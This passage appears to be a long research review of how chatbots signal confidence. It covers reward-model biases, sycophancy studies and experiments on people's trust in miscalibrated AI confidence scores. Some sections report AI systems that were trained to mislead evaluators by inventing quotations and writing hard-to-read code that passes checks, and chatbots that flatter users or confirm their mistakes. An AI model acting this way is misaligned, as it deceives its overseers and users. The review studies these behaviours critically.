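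In a version of the game with feedback, three new groups of 25 players saw Marvin's full answers for 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. In the first group, Marvin's wording always matched whether the answer was right, and players chose correctly 97% of the time. The second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% afterwards, when the wording was reliable. The third group instead saw five needlessly doubtful right answers in the first 20 rounds, and chose correctly 66% of the time in those rounds and 98% afterwards. Players seem to have recovered less fully from early overconfidence than from early underconfidence, though the groups were small and the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players as likely to be careless.

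The reward model's penalty is stronger than people's mild preference, which suggests that human taste isn't the only cause. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this kind of gap directly for five features of style: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as they could, then compared people's choices with those of four reward models and three commercial chatbots used as judges.

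Across all the features, the reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people 39.4% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, they differed more than half the time, usually because the models favoured the vaguer or more jargon-heavy version. The training data was one source of this bias. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and the reward models made this small preference much larger.

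With flattery, however, reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did (about 50% of the time for people), while the chatbots acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. A developer that replaced human raters with AI judges could therefore end up with a model that flatters more than its users want.

None of the five features is stated confidence itself, though vagueness comes closest, so the comparison with hedging is indirect. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, the same training could make a chatbot sound firm while saying things too general to test, and users would find it hard to catch its errors.

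### Training an answer to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training could make wrong answers more convincing overall, not just in tone. They trained small open models on two tasks. In one, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for a quick human check.

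Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged the answers, with three minutes for each story question and ten minutes for each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after RLHF than before, although the share that was correct had barely changed.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers judged right, before → after RLHF |
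|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With two options, guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. They were also more often completely sure of a wrong answer. The trained models achieved this by inventing better quotations and statistics, arguing more consistently for the wrong option, and writing programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, not by adding phrases like "I'm certain". A reader who sees a precise figure and a quotation may well conclude that the system is sure, so this belongs with managed confidence, although Wen and colleagues measured persuasion rather than stated confidence.

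The result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the stories had been cut so short in training that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the original set-up, their models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

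They then switched to a newer model, restored the full stories and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and didn't rerun the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's wrong answers would be.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, since human raters often can't check everything either. They hadn't said so in the paper, where they presented the set-up as ordinary practice. Still, their reply suggests what can be learned from the experiment. Training improves the parts of an answer that the scorer can judge when the scorer can't check the facts, but being right becomes the easier way to score well when it can. Human raters can't check the facts whenever a question is beyond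 them, and nobody has measured how often that happens at the companies that make commercial chatbots.

### Confidence that bends to the user

Training on human approval can also make a chatbot sound surer of a claim because the user believes it. This is part of what researchers call *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. When a chatbot's confidence changes with the user's opinion, that is among the clearest signs that the confidence is managed rather than calibrated.

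The incentive is present in reward models too. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models gave the user's wrong answer the highest score 24% to 63% of the time. The simple correction that worked for hedging failed here because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

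Users can miss sycophancy even when it makes their work worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one after the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and were designed to behave alike, except that one confirmed the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, the students spent more time following bad advice and ended up with worse programs, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable.

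In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any difference. Seven described a difference related to agreement, such as a chatbot that "just validated my ideas". Five noticed something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed nothing. Some who saw a difference blamed themselves. One student thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked an open question.

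When asked about chatbots in everyday life, though, half of the students described ones that changed their answers to keep agreeing, and three treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning of errors. They knew that chatbots do this but mostly failed to recognise it while it was happening. The sample is small, and a difficult programming task leaves little attention for how a chatbot behaves.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal advice, where there is often no right answer to check against. In one of their two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People rated the supportive version's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted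 its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

Participants called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that people mistake flattery for neutral advice. The mistake seems to extend beyond flattery, because the critical chatbot's verdict was also set before the conversation began. But participants volunteered these remarks. Nobody asked them whether they thought the answer had been decided in advance, which is what matters for managed confidence.

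People are much better at noticing sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy, a very large gap. They trusted a chatbot less if it seemed obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more if it seemed excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02), even though it leaves users more confident in their mistakes.

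In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, after the model became excessively sycophantic and caused a public backlash. So many people may have noticed partly because they could compare the update with the version they had been using days before, and partly because gushing praise is easier to spot than quiet agreement. The chatbots in the programming experiment differed only in how much they agreed with users.

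Bo and colleagues report OpenAI's explanation that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". This is the best evidence from a product in wide use that approval can change how a chatbot treats its users' claims. But on OpenAI's account, one part of the training had been restraining the sycophancy that another part encouraged. Chandna and colleagues similarly distinguish ratings from users, who like to be pleased, from ratings by paid annotators, who work to instructions.

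Users who noticed sycophancy didn't always mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% voiced serious concern, for example that it could validate harmful thoughts, and only about 1.3% reported that it had damaged their trust. Others liked it, and some used ChatGPT for emotional support. People who post about sycophancy have usually noticed it already, so these figures don't show how many users never do.

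### Developers' written rules

In their published rules, the leading developers ask for the opposite of what the five reward models favoured. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to overstate or understate its confidence, and to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant. The first draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, came out in May 2024 and ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A 2025 version added that, as a rule of thumb, a model should mention its uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does.

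OpenAI's ranking matches the order that Fein and colleagues used as their standard, apart from the option of not answering. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B reversed the last two places for more than 99% of the wrong answers in school mathematics. A company that trained a chatbot on such a reward model would be working against its own rule on confidence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to use any of the five reward models, and outsiders can't run the same test on the ones the two companies do use.

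## Whether people notice when an AI's confidence score is too high or too low

Users can't test the reward models behind a commercial chatbot, so they have to judge its confidence from its answers. Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving them an AI with deliberately wrong confidence scores and asking them to judge its confidence. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at the National University of Singapore, each with 126 people. In the first, just over a quarter of the people with an overconfident or underconfident AI recognised this. In the second, where the researchers told people that their AI was overconfident or underconfident, about three quarters did.

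### Sorting city photos with an AI's help

Participants chose whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's choice and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The researchers had written every suggestion and score in advance rather than using a real AI. Every participant saw suggestions that were right 70% of the time. Only the confidence scores differed between groups, averaging 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points either side of the average.

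After ten practice photos, participants read definitions of an "unconfident" (underconfident), a well-calibrated and an overconfident AI, and picked the one they thought matched their AI. They also answered questions about trust. Then they did 30 more photos, which the researchers used to measure reliance on the AI.

In the paper's April 2024 version, 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI (28.6%) identified it correctly, as did 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one (26.2%). Random guessing among the three options would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people in both groups said their AI was well calibrated. On a seven-point scale, trust in the confidence scores averaged 4.91 with the underconfident AI, 5.11 with the calibrated one and 4.92 with the overconfident one, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

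What people did with the advice varied a great deal.

| AI's average confidence | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

Adoption is how often people switched to the AI's answer, misuse is how often they switched to a wrong answer, and disuse is how often they didn't switch to a right one. Li and colleagues define all three as percentages of tasks, but the numbers are consistent only if the percentages have different denominators. Adoption seems to be a share of the photos on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, and misuse a share of the person's switches. Disuse is a share of the 21 photos the AI got right, including those the person had already got right, so a disuse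 rate of 73% overstates how often people rejected correct advice.

If people only ever switched to the AI's answer, the disuse rates and accuracy gains imply that, over 30 photos, the average person with the calibrated AI corrected 5.7 wrong answers and changed 2.1 right answers to wrong ones. The overconfident AI led to 5.6 corrections and 3.5 new errors, and the underconfident AI led to 3.5 corrections and 1.5 new errors. Compared with the calibrated AI, confidence that was ten points too high or too low reduced accuracy by about five points.

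Even so, people had some sense of when to switch to the AI's answer. People working alone on these photos averaged 65.1%, so always taking the AI's answer would have added only about five points, and all three groups gained more than that on average. But they switched more readily when the AI's stated confidence was higher, although its advice was equally good.

### What ten photos could reveal

Li and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to notice miscalibration. But participants in the first experiment never learned which of the ten practice answers were right, so they could compare the AI only with their own guesses. Most didn't know the cities well, rating their familiarity at a little over 2 out of 5.

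That comparison is nearly useless here. Suppose a person is right on 65% of the photos, the AI is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 51% of the photos, with both right on 46% and both picking the same wrong city on 5%. The rate of agreement is the same whether the AI states 60% or 80% confidence. A person who assumed their own answers were right would put the AI's accuracy near 51% and might well call even the underconfident AI overconfident. Someone who knew their own accuracy could estimate the AI's from the rate of agreement, but with ten photos the estimate would typically be off by about 33 percentage points.

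Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the AI's. A person working with an AI that sounds sure may become surer too, and so have less reason to think the AI is overconfident.

Feedback on every photo would have helped, but not much. The number of checked answers needed to tell a true accuracy of p₁ from a stated confidence of p₀ is roughly:

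n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated AI to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a miscalibrated one. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7, the top of the fraction is 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.169. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 137 answers. The same calculation for the underconfident AI, which stated 60%, gives about 180.

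Participants checked ten photos, and the AI got seven of them right. A perfectly calibrated AI that stated 80% confidence would get seven or fewer right 32% of the time. Even if participants had checked all 40 photos in the experiment and found 28 right answers, they couldn't have been sure the AI was overconfident, because a calibrated AI would get 28 or fewer right about 9% of the time.

So the 28.6% and 26.2% are poor measures of people's ability to detect miscalibration, because even an attentive person couldn't have done much better than guess. They are better evidence that people mostly assume the score is right when they can't tell. That assumption matters outside the laboratory because chatbot users rarely learn the right answer on the spot either, which is why Li and colleagues left feedback out of the final 30 photos.

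Larger errors are much easier to catch. If an AI states 90% and is right 60% of the time, a user can notice by checking about a dozen answers. When Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5's plain answers to difficult factual questions, the confidence conveyed by the wording was off by 47 points on average, so a user who checked a handful of such answers would have a good chance of noticing. But the user has to check answers at random. Most people probably check the ones that look doubtful, which would tell them little about how often the confident ones are wrong.

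People may not adjust their trust in a model even when they see what happened after each forecast. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people 20 rain forecasts each. After each forecast, people said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the model. Some saw forecasts from a neural network with a calibration error of 0.09, and others saw a corrected version with an error of 0.01. Trust did not appear to differ between these groups, but 20 outcomes are far too few to reveal such a small difference in calibration.

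In another version of the forecasts, Nizri and colleagues chose the outcomes at random and still report no apparent difference in trust. This result is harder to explain away, because participants saw 20 outcomes, and about 17 are enough to tell a forecaster who is right half the time from one who is right 80% of the time. With only 30 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. People may also notice a bad run without rating the model lower for it, or a trust question may be too coarse to detect the effect.

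### Telling people that the score is wrong

In the second city-photo experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people what they call trust calibration support. Before the practice photos, each person read that the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation and an example. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood. After each practice photo they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

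This time 76.2% of the people with the underconfident AI identified it correctly, as did 73.8% of those with the overconfident one. The question was close to a memory test, since it used the same three descriptions participants had read ten photos earlier. Surprisingly, about a quarter still chose a different answer. Some may have forgotten or skimmed the descriptions. Others may have trusted what they saw over what they had read, because seven right answers out of ten is only one fewer than an AI that is 80% confident should get.

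The people who knew about the miscalibration didn't make better use of the AI. The table shows how trust changed between the experiments, followed by the second experiment's results for reliance and accuracy.

| AI's average confidence | Trust in its predictions, first → second experiment | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 4.99 → 4.42 | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
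| 70% (calibrated) | 5.17 → 5.01 | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 5.22 → 4.42 | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, disclosure reduced adoption from 69.6% to 46.1%. The average person changed about 1.7 right answers to wrong ones instead of 3.5, but also corrected fewer wrong answers, 4.1 instead of 5.6. These two changes almost cancelled out, so the gain in accuracy rose by less than one point, which could easily be chance.

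People became more suspicious of the AI in general, but they needed to know which suggestions to doubt. They can't learn that from a statement that the AI is overconfident, because it applies equally to every suggestion, right or wrong.

The statement gave no figure for the AI people were using, so they couldn't learn from it how far to discount the scores. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap was twice the real one, so anyone who took the example literally would have read a score of 80% as 60% and trusted the AI too little. Even people who knew the real gap might not have corrected for it on every photo.

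Overcorrection can't explain the result for the underconfident AI, though. Its users read that such an AI is right more often than its stated confidence suggests, for example 90% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Taken literally, this should have made them rely on it much more. But adoption rose only from 40.5% to 44.9%, which wasn't statistically significant, and trust in the AI's predictions fell.

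Li and colleagues suggest that people judge the AI as they would a coworker, so overconfidence comes across as arrogance and a lack of confidence as a lack of skill, and both put people off. This is plausible, and the word "unconfident" may have added to this reaction, since it sounds like a criticism even when the explanation beside it is closer to a compliment.

Feedback alone doesn't seem to have caused the fall in trust, because the people with the calibrated AI got the same kind of feedback and their trust barely changed. But this comparison is weakened by the fact that the two experiments ran separately, without random assignment between them. Before the second experiment, the group that would get the overconfident AI already had a slightly less favorable attitude to AI than the corresponding group in the first (3.31 against 3.56 out of 5). That difference is small compared with the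 fall in trust of 0.8 points out of 7, but the scales are different and it may account for some of the fall.

Another possibility is that people don't separate an AI's confidence from its accuracy as clearly as researchers do. In the second experiment, people who trusted the scores less also tended to trust the predictions less (correlation 0.65). In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions and had similar trouble distinguishing their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy.

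That study also varied what people learned about the AI beforehand. Some saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the result a lot. Only this warning reliably affected how closely people's case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance. Judging 15 cases didn't improve the match, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the true diagnoses.

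### Labels that are always right or always wrong

The city-photo experiments raised or lowered the AI's average confidence score. Confidence can also be high on the wrong answers and low on the right ones, which does much more damage. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI that was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right on ten of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

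The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where its confidence label was calibrated and by 2 points (95% confidence interval about 0 to 4) where the label was miscalibrated.

Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual way. They count a label as calibrated if the AI was highly confident and right, or slightly confident and wrong, and as miscalibrated if it was highly confident and wrong, or slightly confident and right. If an AI labelled ten answers "highly confident" and got eight right, they would count eight of the labels as calibrated and two as miscalibrated, even if "highly confident" meant an 80% chance of being right.

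On the eight puzzles with calibrated labels, the AI's suggestion was therefore always right when its confidence was high and wrong when it was low, so the AUC was 1. On the seven miscalibrated puzzles this was reversed, so the AUC was 0 and a person would have done best by believing the opposite of every label. The other five suggestions had a medium label. No real system's labels separate right answers from wrong ones this cleanly, so the gap of 18 points is closer to the largest effect labels could have than to what a user would gain from better calibration. Participants also couldn't have learned to treat the two kinds of label differently, because a single AI gave both, mixed together.

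People seem to have simply followed the AI's confidence label. Fregosi and colleagues measured automation bias, which compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. It was 0.46 for miscalibrated suggestions and 0.14 for calibrated ones. They also measured conservatism bias, which compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice with the odds of giving it up. It was 6.29 for miscalibrated suggestions and 0.54 for calibrated ones. When the AI was right but only slightly confident, people mostly kept their own wrong answers.

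The study also reports these measures for high and low confidence, and the results nearly match those for miscalibrated and calibrated advice. Automation bias was 0.46 with high confidence and 0.14 with low confidence, while conservatism bias was 0.53 and 5.96. The results have to be close because both comparisons use the same puzzles, and wrong advice counted as miscalibrated only if its label was high, and right advice only if its label was low. The figures are good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but they don't show whether the effect comes from calibration or from how confident the advice sounds.

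Fregosi and colleagues also raise the possibility that people sensed the miscalibration without being told. On average, people rated the usefulness of calibrated suggestions at 2.21 out of 4 and miscalibrated ones at 2.09. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it could have arisen even if nobody noticed the miscalibration. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87. If people based their ratings only on the confidence label, and five of the eight calibrated suggestions were labeled high but only three of the seven miscalibrated ones were, the averages would be 2.25 and 2.13, which is the same gap of 0.12.

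People may also have recognised some right answers once they saw them, as often happens with puzzles. They would then have rated that advice useful because it was right, whatever they thought of the label. Asking them directly about the AI's confidence, as in the city-photo experiments, would have helped to settle this.

The main result has a related weakness, because each kind of label was used on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, and some of the difference may come from how hard those puzzles were. The difference also depends on how the ten right suggestions were divided among the labels, since a wrong suggestion can hardly raise anyone's accuracy. But 18 points is a large difference, and it fits the finding from the city photos that people responded to changes in the confidence score.

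### Scores with a purpose behind them

Every confidence score in the photo and puzzle experiments was managed, including those that matched the AI's accuracy, because the researchers set them all to suit their experimental designs.

Nobody asked participants whether they thought the scores were the AI's own estimates. The three options in the city-photo question all describe how confidence compares with accuracy, and none gives a reason for a mismatch. The disclosure in the second experiment gave no reason either. A person who reads that an AI is overconfident may well assume the AI made an honest mistake. Neither experiment tested whether learning that someone had raised the scores to make people follow the advice would lower trust further, or make people ignore the scores and judge each photo for themselves.

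Li and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could adjust an AI's confidence to steer users into choices that harm them. In their first experiment, adoption of the AI's advice rose from 40.5% in the group that saw confidence scores averaging 60% to 69.6% in the group that saw scores averaging 80%, but trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. A company that wanted its AI's advice followed more often could raise the scores by a similar amount, and users who never learned the right answers would have almost no way to find out.

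## What people infer from the wording and length of an answer

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to judge, from the prose alone, how likely language models' answers were to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. Internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' usual explanations did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers dictated how sure the models should sound, people's estimates followed that wording.

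### The gap between models and their readers

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Their internal confidence was the probability they gave to the most likely option. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. These questions had no options to compare, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true" as its internal confidence.

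The researchers picked questions whose answers ranged roughly evenly from doubtful to sure, because a random sample would have included few doubtful ones. They used 350 questions for each model tested on multiple choice and 336 for trivia. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants then gave their own answer.

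People who thought they knew a subject well were no better than others at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of the questions on the subject right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Readers also thought the multiple-choice models were more accurate than they were. Readers' calibration error was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM 2, while the models' own errors were 0.10 and 0.15. Some of this overestimation comes from the choice of questions. GPT-3.5 answered 63% of the full collection correctly but only 55% of the selected questions, and GPT-4o mini fell from 85% to 63%. A reader who correctly expected GPT-4o mini to get 85% of ordinary trivia questions right would have been 22 points too confident in this experiment. Readers' difficulty in telling right answers from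 wrong ones is harder to explain this way.

Readers can do worse than chance if the questions are misleading enough. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answers probably looked more plausible. The AUC of 0.59 could therefore be higher or lower with other questions or readers.

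The "default" explanations were also slightly artificial. The prompt told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, which encourages the model to defend it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that in ordinary use, too, a model that has written an answer is most likely to follow it with supporting text, so the explanation can sound surer than the model's internal confidence warrants. They also suggest that training on human preferences rewards detailed, convincing explanations. The experiment can't separate these two effects, and its prompt may have strengthened the first.

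### Confidence on instruction

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations whose confidence the researchers had set in advance. The prompts told the model to begin its explanation with "I am" and to explain why it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, whatever its internal confidence. Each person saw a mixture of all three levels.

One multiple-choice question was about what two carts have in common immediately after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. When prompted to be sure, it supported the answer with the conservation of momentum. When prompted to be unsure, it sounded doubtful and also gave a reason for doubt, suggesting that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. In a shorter unsure version, it ended by giving a different option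 as the correct answer.

People gave higher estimates for the "somewhat sure" answers than for the "not sure" ones, and the highest for the "sure" answers. For every model, both differences had a Bayes factor above 100, meaning the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording mattered as if it didn't. Part of the effect may come from invented doubts like the one about the carts, since a reader who notices a contradiction has good reason to lower their estimate.

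Steyvers and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that people can interpret verbal signs of uncertainty appropriately. But the same result means that whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can manage its users' confidence. A company could make users more or less confident in the same answer by adding one line to the instructions that users never see.

Nobody asked the participants whether they thought the words reflected the model's own estimate, so the experiment can't show whether any of them suspected an instruction. Following the words was a reasonable thing to do. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers, and in ordinary conversation "I'm not sure" usually means that the speaker isn't sure. (Other researchers have tested this readiness to believe with randomly placed hedges.)

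Some evidence suggests that people discount a hedge when they expect hedging anyway. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual people play an adapted version of Zhou and colleagues' geography game in English and in their other language. Japanese-English bilinguals were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so a hedge may be a weaker sign of doubt to them.

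GPT-4o followed the same convention. When the researchers asked it to include an expression of confidence, it mostly chose weak ones like "I think" in Japanese, while 80% of its choices in Mandarin were strong. The extra hedging in Japanese didn't make people safer, because they discounted it. Discounting it is close to recognising that a house style has shaped the wording, although the experiment didn't ask people why they relied on a reply. They had also learned the convention over a lifetime of hearing Japanese, and users have no comparable experience of a particular company's chatbot.

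Tone can also affect how carefully people read without changing how much they say they trust the system. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people one explanation each of an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in an illustrated scene was morally acceptable. They planted errors in most of the explanations and assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone at random. A confident tone, with phrases like "without doubt", cut the odds that someone reported an error by about 39% compared with the neutral tone. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed.

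People reported fewer errors when the explanations sounded confident, but the drop included false alarms about sound explanations, so the tone may have made people less willing to report any error rather than less able to find one. The explanations also came from GPT-4V, an old model, and concerned moral questions, where people who already agree with a verdict may not look hard at the reasoning. Still, a researcher who measured only trust would have found no effect of tone.

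### Longer answers seem surer

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference. Both figures are slightly lower than those for the default explanations, as expected when the words "sure" and "not sure" are unrelated to whether an answer is right.

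Steyvers and colleagues infer that people were reading shallowly and treating length as a sign of accuracy. That makes length a form of stated confidence, even if the answer never claims to be sure. The only difference between the prompts for long and short explanations was an instruction to be brief. A developer that prefers detailed answers could therefore raise its users' confidence without meaning to.

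The pattern may not hold for every task. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning problems, which ranged from 42 to 150 words. In seven of the answers, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one and left the reasoning intact. The professionals caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

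People didn't catch the most errors in the short answers, as they should have if longer answers were simply more convincing. But the estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 36% to 71% for the medium length alone. Each problem also seems to have had only one answer, so each length included only two or three wrong answers, and some of those errors may have been easier to spot. The task was also different because readers could catch an error by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning, which is impossible when the reasons consistently support a wrong answer.

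### Matching the words to the model's confidence

If people follow the words, then words that track internal confidence should make their estimates better. Steyvers and colleagues tested this without running a new experiment. Every question in the second experiment had appeared with all three levels of confidence, seen by different people, so they could keep the estimates where the wording happened to fit and discard the rest:

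- "not sure" if internal confidence was at or below a lower threshold
- "somewhat sure" if it was between the two thresholds
- "sure" if it was above the upper threshold

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. If the model's internal confidence in the answer about the carts had been 0.9, the analysis would have kept only the estimates of people who read "I am sure". Such a rule would keep about a third of all the estimates.

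| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default wording | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: readers, default wording | AUC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched wording closed about a third to two thirds of the gap in discrimination. With GPT-4o mini, readers were better calibrated than the model, whose internal confidence was too low on these questions.

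The table somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUC was 0.65 and their calibration error was 0.20, so a little over half of the improvement remained. Another 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound either more or less confident, and the same kind of filtering gave an AUC of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

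None of the participants in these experiments used a system whose wording always matched its internal confidence. They saw "I am sure" as often on answers the system had low confidence in as on answers it had high confidence in. If users of a system with matched wording could check some of its answers, they might learn to give its words more weight, and the benefit could then be larger than the simulation suggests.

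Better estimates didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions, though. Across the experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Keeping only the matched wording didn't raise their accuracy.

Much of this follows from there being four options. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the other three options share the remaining 1 − p, so someone who rejects the model's answer and picks another at random is right with probability (1 − p)/3. That is better than p only if p is below 1/4. But the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 1/4, so if the model's internal confidence is roughly calibrated, a random switch never helps. For example, when the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right,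 switching at random cuts the chance to 20%.

Participants who switched were right more often than the 20% or so expected from random guessing, so they had some knowledge of their own, though less than the model. Such a person can learn from a well-placed "I'm not sure" that an answer is doubtful, but not which other answer is right.

Participants couldn't look anything up, ask an expert or decline to answer, so the experiment didn't test the warning where it would be most useful. Someone with time to check ten of 40 answers would find more errors by checking the ones marked "not sure", and the improvement in AUC is a better guide to that benefit than the unchanged scores.

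### Whether newer models have closed the gap

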